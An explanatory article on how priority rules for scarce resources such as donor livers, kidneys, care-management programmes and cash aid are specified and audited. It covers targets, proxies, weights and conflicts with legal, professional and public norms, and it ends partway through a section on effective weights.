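# Priority rules in algorithmic resource allocation: how they are specified, tested and audited against social norms

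## What a priority rule is and what it is judged against

A priority rule sets the order in which claimants to a scarce resource are served. Transplant networks use such rules for organs, housing agencies for flats, hospitals for intensive-care beds and aid programmes for cash. Many of the rules are now formulas, which a computer uses to calculate a score from a few facts about each person and rank people by that score. Someone has to decide beforehand which facts count and how much weight each gets, and those decisions determine who goes without when there is not enough for everyone.

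In an invented case, a hospital has one donated liver and three patients it would fit. Ana is the sickest, with a 70 percent chance of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Her general health is poor, so a new liver would give her only about four more years, and she joined the list three months ago. Ben's risk of death is 20 percent, and he would gain eighteen years and has waited nine months. Chloe's risk is 10 percent, and she would gain nine years and has waited three years.

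A sickest-first rule gives the liver to Ana, a rule based on the greatest gain in years gives it to Ben, and a plain queue gives it to Chloe. All three rules rest on correct medical facts, and more facts of the same kind would not settle which rule the hospital should adopt. The bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel made this point in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (The Lancet, 2009): "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

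### The parts of a rule

The target of a rule is the quantity it is designed to predict or maximise. The target is death without a transplant for the rule that favours Ana, and years of life gained for the rule that favours Ben. American liver allocation relies heavily on urgency, which doctors measure with a score called MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) that runs from 6 to about 40. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) reports that deaths on the waiting list vary strongly with a candidate's first score.

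An attribute is a characteristic of a person or a match that earns points. A rating scale is the curve that turns a person's value on one attribute into a score between 0 and 1. A weight is the share of the total score that an attribute can contribute. Together they give the general form of a points rule:

Sᵢ = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the facts about claimant i, rₖ is the rating scale for attribute k, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1, and the claimant with the highest S comes first. Suppose the hospital gives urgency half the weight, benefit 0.3 and waiting 0.2:

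| Attribute and rating scale | Weight | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: 90-day risk of death, from 0 to 100 percent | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Benefit: years gained, full marks at 20 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Waiting: time on the list, full marks at 5 years | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Total score | | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.305 |

Ana's total is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.42, and she wins narrowly. If the hospital gives full marks for benefit at 18 years instead of 20, Ben's benefit rating rises to 1 and his total to 0.430, while Ana's total rises only to 0.427, so the liver goes to Ben. The patients and the weights are the same, so a reader who looked only at the weights could not tell why the order had changed.

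The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes organ allocation policy in the United States, uses much the same vocabulary in its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* and calls the total the composite allocation score. It adopted such a score for lungs first and has been preparing others organ by organ, partly through surveys in which people compare pairs of attributes, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes. The list of attributes can be ready long before the weights, but it cannot rank patients without them. OPTN published preliminary attributes for hearts in 2024, yet according to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), nobody had proposed weights by early 2026.

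A rule's cutoff is the point on the scale at which service stops or treatment changes. For one liver, it is the top score, and for a programme with fifty places, it is the fiftieth-highest score. A rule can also have internal cutoffs. American policy sorts donated kidneys by an index of expected quality, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, in which a lower percentage is better. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) sets out the index's four bands, with breaks after 20, 34 and 85 percent. Each band has its own order of priority among patients, so a kidney at 20 percent and a kidney at 21 percent are allocated under different priorities.

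The tie-break decides between claimants whom the rest of the rule ranks equally. How often it matters depends on what counts as a tie, which is less obvious when the scores are estimates. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* treats this as an open statistical question for MELD.

Some priority rules apply their criteria in strict order instead of adding them up. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) summarises one such rule, the Swiss regulation on donor organs. Patients whose lives are at immediate risk come first, then those who would benefit most medically, and waiting time decides only between patients who are still tied. A long wait can therefore never make up for a lower risk, as it can under a weighted sum. If the hospital compared raw percentages in this way, Ana would go ahead of Ben even with a risk of 21 percent against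 his 20, however long he had waited.

### Allocation principles and the objection each one meets

The attributes reflect older ideas about who deserves to come first. Persad and colleagues sort eight of these principles into four groups. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters morally, and flawed if it counts something that should not matter, such as wealth. An insufficient principle can still be useful in a larger system, but a flawed one makes any system that includes it flawed.

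When a resource can't be divided, treating people equally means giving them equal chances. A lottery does this. It is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores how much each person would benefit, so someone who would gain 40 years has the same chance as someone who would gain four months. Queues favour people who hear about the service early, travel easily and have no shift to miss or child to mind, so in practice they are not the natural lottery they resemble. For this reason, Persad and colleagues call first-come, first-served flawed, but the lottery only insufficient. Chloe's three years on the list may reflect both her patience and when she found a good doctor.

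Priority to the worst off has two versions, depending on whether "worst off" refers to a person's state today or to their whole life. Sickest-first considers only their state today. A familiar objection, also raised against choosing Ana, is that it ignores how patients will fare after treatment. Persad and colleagues make the less familiar objection that a patient with slowly advancing liver disease looks healthier than Ana this week but may be worse off than she is now by the time their own liver fails. Passing over such patients makes sense if another organ will be available for them later, but in a lasting shortage there may not be one. They conclude that sickest-first, the principle that governs most emergency rooms, is fundamentally flawed. Youngest-first considers the whole life and favours those who have lived the fewest years. Applied strictly, it puts a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old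 woman, which many people find wrong, and it also ignores prognosis.

The greatest total benefit can mean the most lives saved or the most years of life gained. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Saving the 20-year-old gains more years of life, but saving the three 70-year-olds saves more lives. Neither total depends on who gets the benefit, so an extra year counts the same for someone who has already had many as for someone who has had few.

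A priority rule can count future contribution, as when health authorities vaccinate vaccine makers first, or past contribution, as when a former organ donor gets priority for an organ. The objection to counting contribution is that it is open to abuse and requires prying into people's lives. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle considered social worth when allocating scarce dialysis machines, and critics attacked it for favouring parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues would count future usefulness only in some public health emergencies, and past service only for people who are irreplaceable and have made a serious sacrifice.

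Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines youngest-first, prognosis, saving the most lives and a lottery, with usefulness added in emergencies. People between roughly 15 and 40 get the highest priority. They say it is a framework and not an algorithm. It gives a list of attributes and a rough curve for age but no weights, so two hospitals could both adopt it in good faith, weight prognosis differently and send Ana's liver to different people.

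The list has also changed since 2009. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* reproduces a later version by Emanuel and Persad that has five values, including priority to people disadvantaged by income, race, ethnicity or religion. In the earlier paper, "worst off" meant the sick and the young.

### Three things that people call a social norm

Saying that a rule departs from social norms means little unless we know which norms. A norm here is a standard for who should come first, and such standards come from the law, the professions and the public.

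eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, the online text of a US federal regulation from 1999, requires policies that make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, and rank candidates from most to least medically urgent. It also forbids relying on a candidate's place of residence except where the other aims require it. Urgency and best use conflict in a case like Ana's, because a sicker patient has a stronger claim from urgency but often a weaker claim from best use. The regulation sets no numerical threshold at which an urgent transplant becomes futile.

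Professional standards that look similar can differ in detail. *Allocating limited health care resources*, part of the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics, tells physicians to support policies based on urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and change in quality of life. It rules out social worth and a patient's own contribution to the illness. Where patients do not differ substantially, it calls for an objective mechanism, and the AMA's *Access and health equity during a pandemic* gives a lottery as the example. The two documents differ slightly on quality of life. The code of ethics lists change in quality of life among the proper criteria, while the pandemic page treats quality of life as a subjective judgment and a problematic criterion. Citations of "the AMA standard" therefore need to name the specific document.

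Surveys show what people accept. Krütli and colleagues put an imaginary shortage of 100 kidneys for 500 patients to 1,267 respondents in Switzerland. Among lay people 83.8 percent called sickest-first fair and 69.5 percent said the same of the waiting list, the two principles that Persad and colleagues throw out. General practitioners gave their highest rating to prognosis, at 79.7 percent, with sickest-first at 74.5. Both groups thought a lottery very unfair. (The doctors' answers are opinions too. A professional standard is what the profession has adopted, which its members may or may not like.)

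Results from a single country are limited evidence of what the public prefers. Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, reviews other surveys and finds no single public preference. British respondents ranked saving the most lives above treating the sickest first, while German focus groups could not choose between success and urgency. Bunnik also sees little evidence that the public and health professionals weigh success and urgency differently. The Swiss results are hard to reconcile with that last claim, because general practitioners' odds of calling prognosis fair were more than three times those of lay people.

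The three kinds of norms conflict with one another in ways that affect patients. Bunnik reports that lay people repeatedly say in surveys that they want to count it against patients if they brought their illness on themselves. The AMA forbids this, and Bunnik rejects it as incompatible with equal moral worth. Doctors in a full intensive-care unit might save more lives by moving a ventilator from one patient to another with better prospects, but the law in several European countries does not allow it, according to *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*. Ethicists and the AMA recommend a lottery for close cases, but it is among the methods the Swiss public likes least.

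Scholars disagree about whether public opinion should count at all. Krütli and colleagues argue that in a democracy no rule lasts without majority support. Bunnik answers, in effect, that what people want does not settle what policy ought to be. A value audit, which checks whether a rule's implied priorities match the stated ones or an accepted norm, does not have to resolve this dispute, but the auditor does have to name the norm. If a hospital gives Ana the liver, it does what most Swiss lay people call fair and what Swiss law puts first, but Persad and colleagues would still fault it. If the audit report said only that the hospital "complied with ethical norms", readers could not tell which norm the auditor had used.

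### Where a rule can come apart from its norm

Even with the norm fixed, things can go wrong at several points between it and the patient, and they call for different evidence.

One gap lies between the norm and the written rule. A rule's stated priority is what its authors say it favours, and its implied priority is what its rankings favour. American liver policy once offered organs, in general, to the sickest candidates first, but only within the fixed boundaries of a local service area or region, so a very sick patient outside the boundary could come after a healthier one inside it. *Organ Transplants* (2020), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, recounts that the federal health department ordered a change in July 2018 to bring the policy closer to the regulation, and that the new policy took effect in February 2020. OPTN found the same kind of boundaries in its kidney policy.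 Comparing the policy's text with the regulation was enough to find this gap, without patient data. Judging whether the boundaries were justified took more than comparing the texts, because the regulation allows geography to count where it serves other aims, and a liver that travels too far may go to waste.

The code or model that carries out a rule can also differ from the rule as written. For example, until October 2024, the formula for the kidney quality index rated a kidney lower if the donor was Black or had hepatitis C. When He and colleagues compared the year before the network removed both terms with the year after, they found that kidneys from Black donors rose from 6.9 to 16.9 percent of the best band, with the same cutoffs in both years. A written instruction to match the longest-lasting kidneys with the longest-living patients could have stayed the same while a coefficient in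 the model determined which kidneys those were. Similarly, equations that estimate kidney function included a term for race, which caused Black candidates to lose waiting time. The network began correcting this in 2023. To find such problems, an auditor needs the formula and its inputs, not just the policy document.

The last gap is between the ranking and who gets the resource. For each donated kidney, a computer produces a ranked list of candidates, called a match run, and the local organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer the kidney in that order. It can also bypass the list and offer the kidney to a hospital it thinks likely to accept, which may then give it to any of its own patients. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 4,595 transplants allocated this way in 2024, or 22.6 percent of kidney transplants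 from deceased donors.

The usual defence of allocating kidneys out of sequence is that they are hard to place and would otherwise go to waste. Yu and colleagues tested this on 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. The in-sequence kidneys went to candidates at a median position of 9 on the list, and the out-of-sequence kidneys to candidates at a median position of 462. Out-of-sequence recipients had spent less time on dialysis (a median of 2.7 years against 4.7, among those who had been on it at all), more of them had private insurance (29.1 percent against 23.0) and fewer were Black (32.4 percent against 40.3). Patient and transplant survival was about the same in the two groups. By 2024, allocation typically departed from the sequence at around position 28, which is early for a kidney when the donor's other kidney had just been accepted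 in sequence. The comparison cannot prove that every one of these kidneys would have been placed in sequence, but it makes the defence hard to accept as a general account.

He and colleagues found that the share fell from 20.2 to 16.8 percent in the year to October 2025. They do not attribute all of the decline to the new quality index, because regulators also began acting against the practice in August 2025.

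An auditor also cannot always rely on the records to show who was passed over. In a December 2025 letter, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, described "open offers", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organisation then typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the system, so the records wrongly show that the first patient turned the organ down.

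## How the choice of target sets priorities

A badly chosen target can put people in the wrong order even if the model predicts the target very well, the code is correct and every offer goes out in sequence. This mistake is made before the rule is applied, whereas a procurement organisation that skips down a match run breaks an existing rule.

Designers can rarely measure what they care about. They want to know how ill someone is, or how much a treatment would help, but they have only billing records or a few years of follow-up. So they train the model on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. The ranking comes out right if the proxy has the same relation to what it stands for in everybody, but if that relation differs between groups, the model learns the difference too. The usual accuracy tests miss this because they compare the predictions with the proxy.

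Suppose two patients each have six chronic illnesses. Their health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on the first and $1,600 on the second, who has trouble getting time off for appointments, so their annual costs are $12,000 and $9,600. A model that predicts these costs exactly will rank the first patient well above the second, who would need 7.5 illnesses to reach the same cost. In general, if cost is C = s × H, where H is the amount of illness and s is the spending per unit of illness, a ranking by C is guaranteed to match a ranking by H only when s is the same for everyone.

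### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) documents this pattern in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing, easier appointments and help coordinating treatment. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and did not use race as an input.

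The study drew on records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score reached the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the number of active chronic conditions in Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had worse results than White patients with the same score on laboratory and clinical measures such as blood pressure, blood sugar control and kidney function.

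The software predicted costs accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked the software against its own target would have passed it. The problem was in the spending itself, because the health system spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study points to barriers such as poverty, distance and inflexible work, and to weaker trust between Black patients and their doctors. The health system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

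To show how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping patients across the cutoff. They compared the White patient just above it with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure, 46.5 percent, comes from swaps that used each patient's actual illness, which a working model would have to predict. It is often mistakenly cited as the result of a better algorithm. In new models trained on the same records, the Black share of the top 3 percent was 14.1 percent with total cost as the target, 21.0 percent with avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 percent with the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target alone therefore nearly doubled the share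 but still left it far below 46.5 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. All these numbers describe software and spending from a decade ago and should not be taken to describe what hospitals use today. They are still some of the clearest evidence that the choice of target can make an algorithm racially biased even when its designer leaves race out of the inputs.

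Even the count of conditions is a proxy. A care-management programme is meant to improve health, so its ideal target would be how much each patient stands to benefit from it. That is far harder to estimate, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems instead assume that those with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### The British liver score and its five-year limit

The United Kingdom tried to predict the gain directly. Before 2018, it offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients by need. In November 2013 a working group began looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of NHS Blood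 and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. The new scheme began in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's page for clinicians, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the expected results as more life-years gained from the livers and fewer deaths among people waiting.

The Transplant Benefit Score at the centre of the scheme comes from two statistical models. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, call them M1 and M2. M1 predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list without a transplant. M2 predicts how long the same patient will survive after receiving the particular liver on offer. Each model yields a survival curve S(t), the chance that the patient is still alive t years from now, and the area under such a curve up to year five is the number of years the patient can expect to live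 within those five. The score is the difference between the two areas:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt

Here S₂ comes from M2 and S₁ from M1. Because S₂ depends on the donor as well as the patient, two livers that arrive on the same day can produce different rankings. The policy lists 16 facts about the recipient, among them age, blood results and tumour size, and six about the donor. (*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, an ethics paper, counts 21 and seven.)

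The score determines only some liver allocations. It ranks adults and larger children with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who are not in the most urgent categories, and it applies only to livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres, which choose the recipients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the country carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. Over the same period, 2,389 livers reached patients through named offers made in order of score, excluding a suspension in spring 2020.

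Why five years? The developers had follow-up data for that long and not for longer. The limit sounds like a technicality, but a year of life beyond it counts for nothing. Suppose a liver would suit either of two invented patients:

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
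| Gain that the score counts | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Years lived in all, with the transplant | 30 | 10.5 |
| Years lived in all, without it | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 8 |

The older patient gets the liver because 24 of the younger patient's 25 extra years fall after the limit. Even if every prediction in the table is exactly right, the ranking is the reverse of what a reader would expect from "life-years gained".

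The limit also has a less obvious effect. Both patients in the table can expect 4.5 years with a transplant, so their order depends entirely on who would die sooner without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the real score behaves much like this. About 85 percent of recipients survive five years, which puts expected survival near 4.5 years for most groups, so M2 has little influence on the order. On this reading, the scheme's implied priority is mostly need, although its stated priority is benefit.

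### Age, cancer and the two models

Attia, Webb and colleagues tested the effect of age in a modelling study published in 2024. They took the blood results and ages of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data, and calculated scores for the 1,808 patients with complete records who were ill enough for the waiting list. Three standard measures of severity, including the UK's own UKELD and the American MELD, showed no difference between the age groups. The scores differed a great deal:

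| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups' predictions differ by 26 days with a transplant and 598 days without one, so nearly all of the older group's advantage comes from the waiting-list model. This strongly supports the view that the score mostly measures need. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still below the minimum severity for listing (a UKELD of 49), whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank by severity, gave older patients no such priority.

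The study models who would score highly, not who received a liver, and its synthetic inputs add some uncertainty. Registry data provide a partial check. NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review found that the age mix of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly between periods, although the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. TechInformed, citing BBC figures, reported that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. It put the later gap at 156 days in one place and at more than 200 in another, both several times the earlier gap.

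In 2023 a liver specialist went further, telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove the specialist's claim, but they are little guide to a younger patient's chances, since the reply does not include how many people of that age were waiting or how ill they were.

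A patient group foresaw the age problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began, writing in an official consultation that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients." Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be, and blame a common habit of looking for unfairness in the list of inputs. The scheme's public material set out the inputs prominently but gave much less attention to the target.

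A different fault affected patients with cancer. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues (2023) reported results that made no clinical sense in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the waiting list means a smaller predicted gain from a transplant and therefore a lower place on the list. In the scheme's first three years, the score rarely allocated a liver to a patient with cancer.

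The likely cause is that the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data for each. Those with cancer may have been healthier in other respects. Each set of coefficients can look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appears only when someone changes "no cancer" to "cancer" for the same patient and reruns the calculation. A longer time horizon would not have fixed this, because the prediction itself was wrong. For younger patients, the prediction may be right and the target may be the reason they get low priority, so the two complaints need different fixes.

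Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, answered the letter in The Lancet. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that early transplants serve them poorly because the cancer returns. This is a fair reason to give some of these patients lower priority, but it does not explain why adding a tumour to a patient's record should raise their predicted survival. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates behind the score in October 2022, before the letter appeared. In May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

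### The case for the score

The scheme's developers chose the score by simulation. Allen and colleagues built M1 and M2 from registry data, then used a separate group of patients to simulate who would have received each liver under three rules. The first ranked patients by need (M1 alone), the second by expected outcome after transplant, often called utility (M2 alone), and the third by the benefit score, which combines the two. They compared deaths on the waiting list and patient life-years under each rule with what had actually happened, and the benefit score performed best. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, adds that British policy judges any national scheme by survival from registration. A scheme judged by survival after transplant could look good by avoiding the sickest patients.

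In the first two years after the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival from listing rose, while survival after transplant did not fall. Younger people did not have a higher death rate than older ones. Attia, Webb and colleagues, whose study is the main evidence against the score, acknowledge that death rates evened out across the age range once allocation shifted from younger to older patients.

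This last point changes what the age gap means. If a 62-year-old and a 35-year-old have the same blood results but the older one is much likelier to die this year, a sickest-first rule ought to favour the older one, and severity scores that ignore age had been hiding a real difference in risk. Younger patients would then have to wait longer for both groups to have equal chances of surviving the wait. This argument depends heavily on whether M1 is right to predict that younger patients would survive 861 days without a transplant and older ones 263. Attia, Webb and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may have distorted these predictions. One bias is hard to avoid because the sickest people leave the list when they get a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. The evening-out of deaths suggests that M1 was not wildly wrong on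 average, but it does not show that its prediction for any one patient is accurate.

The later figures are less clear than the early ones. In the ninety-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11 percent before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since. Within two years of joining, the share was 12 to 14 percent before and 9 to 14 percent after. Patient survival one year after transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and the scheme introduced the score at the same time as it replaced regional offering with a national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or a better measure of need, accounts for the lives saved. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations, although the earlier simulation gives some reason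 to credit the formula.

A longer limit might have put the young first less often than the invented example implies. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* follows patients well beyond five years and compares people who had a transplant with people who did not. The gain from a transplant was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 from 70 upward. The youngest adults gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because they lived longer without a transplant. These comparisons are rough because doctors do not choose transplant recipients at random, and the method still counts years only up to a fixed limit, which again disadvantages the young most. Even so, a longer limit would probably remove much of older patients' advantage without reversing the order of the list.

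### What the patient groups and the official review wanted

In April 2025 seven patient organisations sent a joint statement to the official review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) includes the text. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked for a review of the weight given to age and for more emphasis on life-years beyond the five-year cap, now that longer-term data exist. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it publicly.

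The groups' other main request was that quality of life should count, because a survival target does not measure relief from suffering, however long its horizon. One patient in the statement describes an itch so constant that sleep and work became impossible. Another, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, had been too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. The groups conceded that quality of life is hard to measure across different diseases, and the AMA, in the pandemic guidance discussed in the previous section, considers it too subjective to use.

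The review committee's recommendations were close to several of these demands. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft of September 2025, quotes and paraphrases them. The committee called for a score based on need that included quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and said that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

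Switching the target to need would be a smaller change than it sounds if the present score already ranks patients mostly by need. The stated priority would then match the implied one, and the argument would shift to what counts as need. Removing age from the score would underestimate the danger to older patients if they die sooner than younger patients at the same severity. Narayanan and colleagues also dislike this remedy because they think removing sensitive inputs is usually ineffective and can backfire. They prefer better data, or a formula that maximises benefit while limiting how far the ages of recipients may depart from what society considers fair, which someone would have to define.

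The review has finished, but no policy published up to January 2026 includes a new score based on it. The British Liver Trust explained during the review that the decision rests with the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported in November that analysts were examining the likely impact of the recommendations. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the work was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, but gave no start date. Rowe, one of the current score's best-known critics, co-wrote both the Lancet letter and the study of age. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and lists age first among the recipient's characteristics.

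For hearts, the same body has changed an age group's priority without changing any survival model. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. They had previously ranked below adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that doctors and families had pressed for the change because children were waiting five times as long as adults.

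### Need and gain as rival targets

People can be ranked by need, which is how badly they will do without help, or by gain, which is how much difference the help will make. The two rankings agree when the worst-off also benefit most, as health systems assume in care management. Cash aid is a good setting for testing that assumption because researchers can give money to randomly chosen villages and compare the results with those in villages that received none.

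*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, American Economic Review, 2025) compares ranking households by deprivation, or need, with ranking them by impact, or gain. The data came from a large experiment in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about 1,000 dollars each to poor households in villages chosen at random from a group of 653. Machine-learning models used facts recorded before the transfers to predict how well off each household would be without the money, for the deprivation ranking, and how much the money would change its situation, for the impact ranking.

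The rankings differed enough to matter. The study concludes that targeting on deprivation alone is generally unattractive for social welfare, even for a planner who cares a great deal about redistribution. Many people will find this surprising, and an invented pair of households makes the logic easier to follow. Household A lives on 100 dollars a month, and a transfer would raise that by 10. Household B lives on 200, and the same transfer would raise it by 40. Need picks A and gain in dollars picks B. A planner who thinks a dollar matters more to poorer people must decide how much more, and economists express this through a utility function u(c), where c is what a household consumes:

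| How the planner values consumption | Worth of a small extra sum to A relative to B | Value of A's gain | Value of B's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(c) = ln c | 2 times | 0.095 | 0.182 | B |
| u(c) = −1/c | 4 times | 0.00091 | 0.00083 | A |

Both planners favour the poor, but they choose different households. The relative worth in the second column is a welfare weight, and a later section explains how researchers estimate the weights behind a real programme. Haushofer and colleagues found that in the villages they studied, the differences in gain between households were usually large enough to outweigh even strong concern for the poorest.

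It is uncertain how far this finding applies elsewhere. Every eligible household had passed a poverty test (a thatched roof), so the study compares poor households with one another. In a population that included better-off households, need would vary more and the case for ranking by need would be stronger. The transfers were also large single payments, which a family can invest, and the ranking by gain might be different for a monthly food allowance.

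Gain is also harder to estimate than need, because it is the difference between two outcomes and nobody ever sees both for the same person. If two survival predictions are each typically off by six months and their errors are unrelated, the difference between them is typically off by about eight and a half months. In Kenya, randomly assigning villages at least gave unbiased estimates of the average gain for groups of similar households. No transplant service randomly assigns livers to measure their effect. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* finds that most countries still rely on urgency scores such as MELD, and this lack of randomized evidence is one reason.

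Need is easier to measure than gain, but it is not a neutral target. A rule based on need counts a person's bad prospects and ignores whether help would improve them. In the earlier example of the three liver patients, it places Ana ahead of Ben, although she would gain four years and he would gain eighteen. A rule based on gain favours people who can turn the resource into whatever the designers measure. In a village, these may be families with land or a business to invest in. In a hospital, they are patients without other serious illnesses, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that adjusting life-years for quality can push disabled people down the list. American officials faced a similar objection on behalf of older patients when they considered ranking kidney candidates by life-years gained.

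The horizon can also determine how much the two targets differ in practice. A five-year limit would count most of Ana's four years but exclude most of Ben's eighteen, so a hospital that chose gain to favour patients like Ben could end up with a formula that gives the liver to Ana.

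## How weights, processing order and scarcity change what a rule does

A hospital can choose the right target, measure every patient accurately and still rank patients in an order nobody intended. The weights may affect the ranking less than their sizes suggest. The sequence in which places are filled can cancel an advantage the rule is meant to give, and a cut in supply can change who benefits even if the formula stays the same.

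### Nominal and effective weight

An attribute's nominal weight is the weight written into the points rule. Its effective weight is how much it changes the ranking, which also depends on how much claimants differ on that attribute. If all claimants have the same rating on it, the attribute adds the same amount to every total and changes nobody's place, whether its nominal weight is 5 percent or 50 percent.

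The invented hospital gave urgency half the weight, benefit 0.3 and waiting 0.2. Suppose that its sickest patients now get livers through a separate emergency route, so that everyone left on the list has a risk of death between 10 and 14 percent. A rough measure of effective weight multiplies each nominal weight w by σ, the standard deviation of the ratings (roughly, how far a typical patient is from the average), and divides by the sum of these products:

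eₖ = wₖσₖ / Σⱼ wⱼσⱼ

| Attribute | Nominal weight | Standard deviation of ratings | Product | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 5 percent |
| Benefit | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 60 percent |
| Waiting | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 35 percent |

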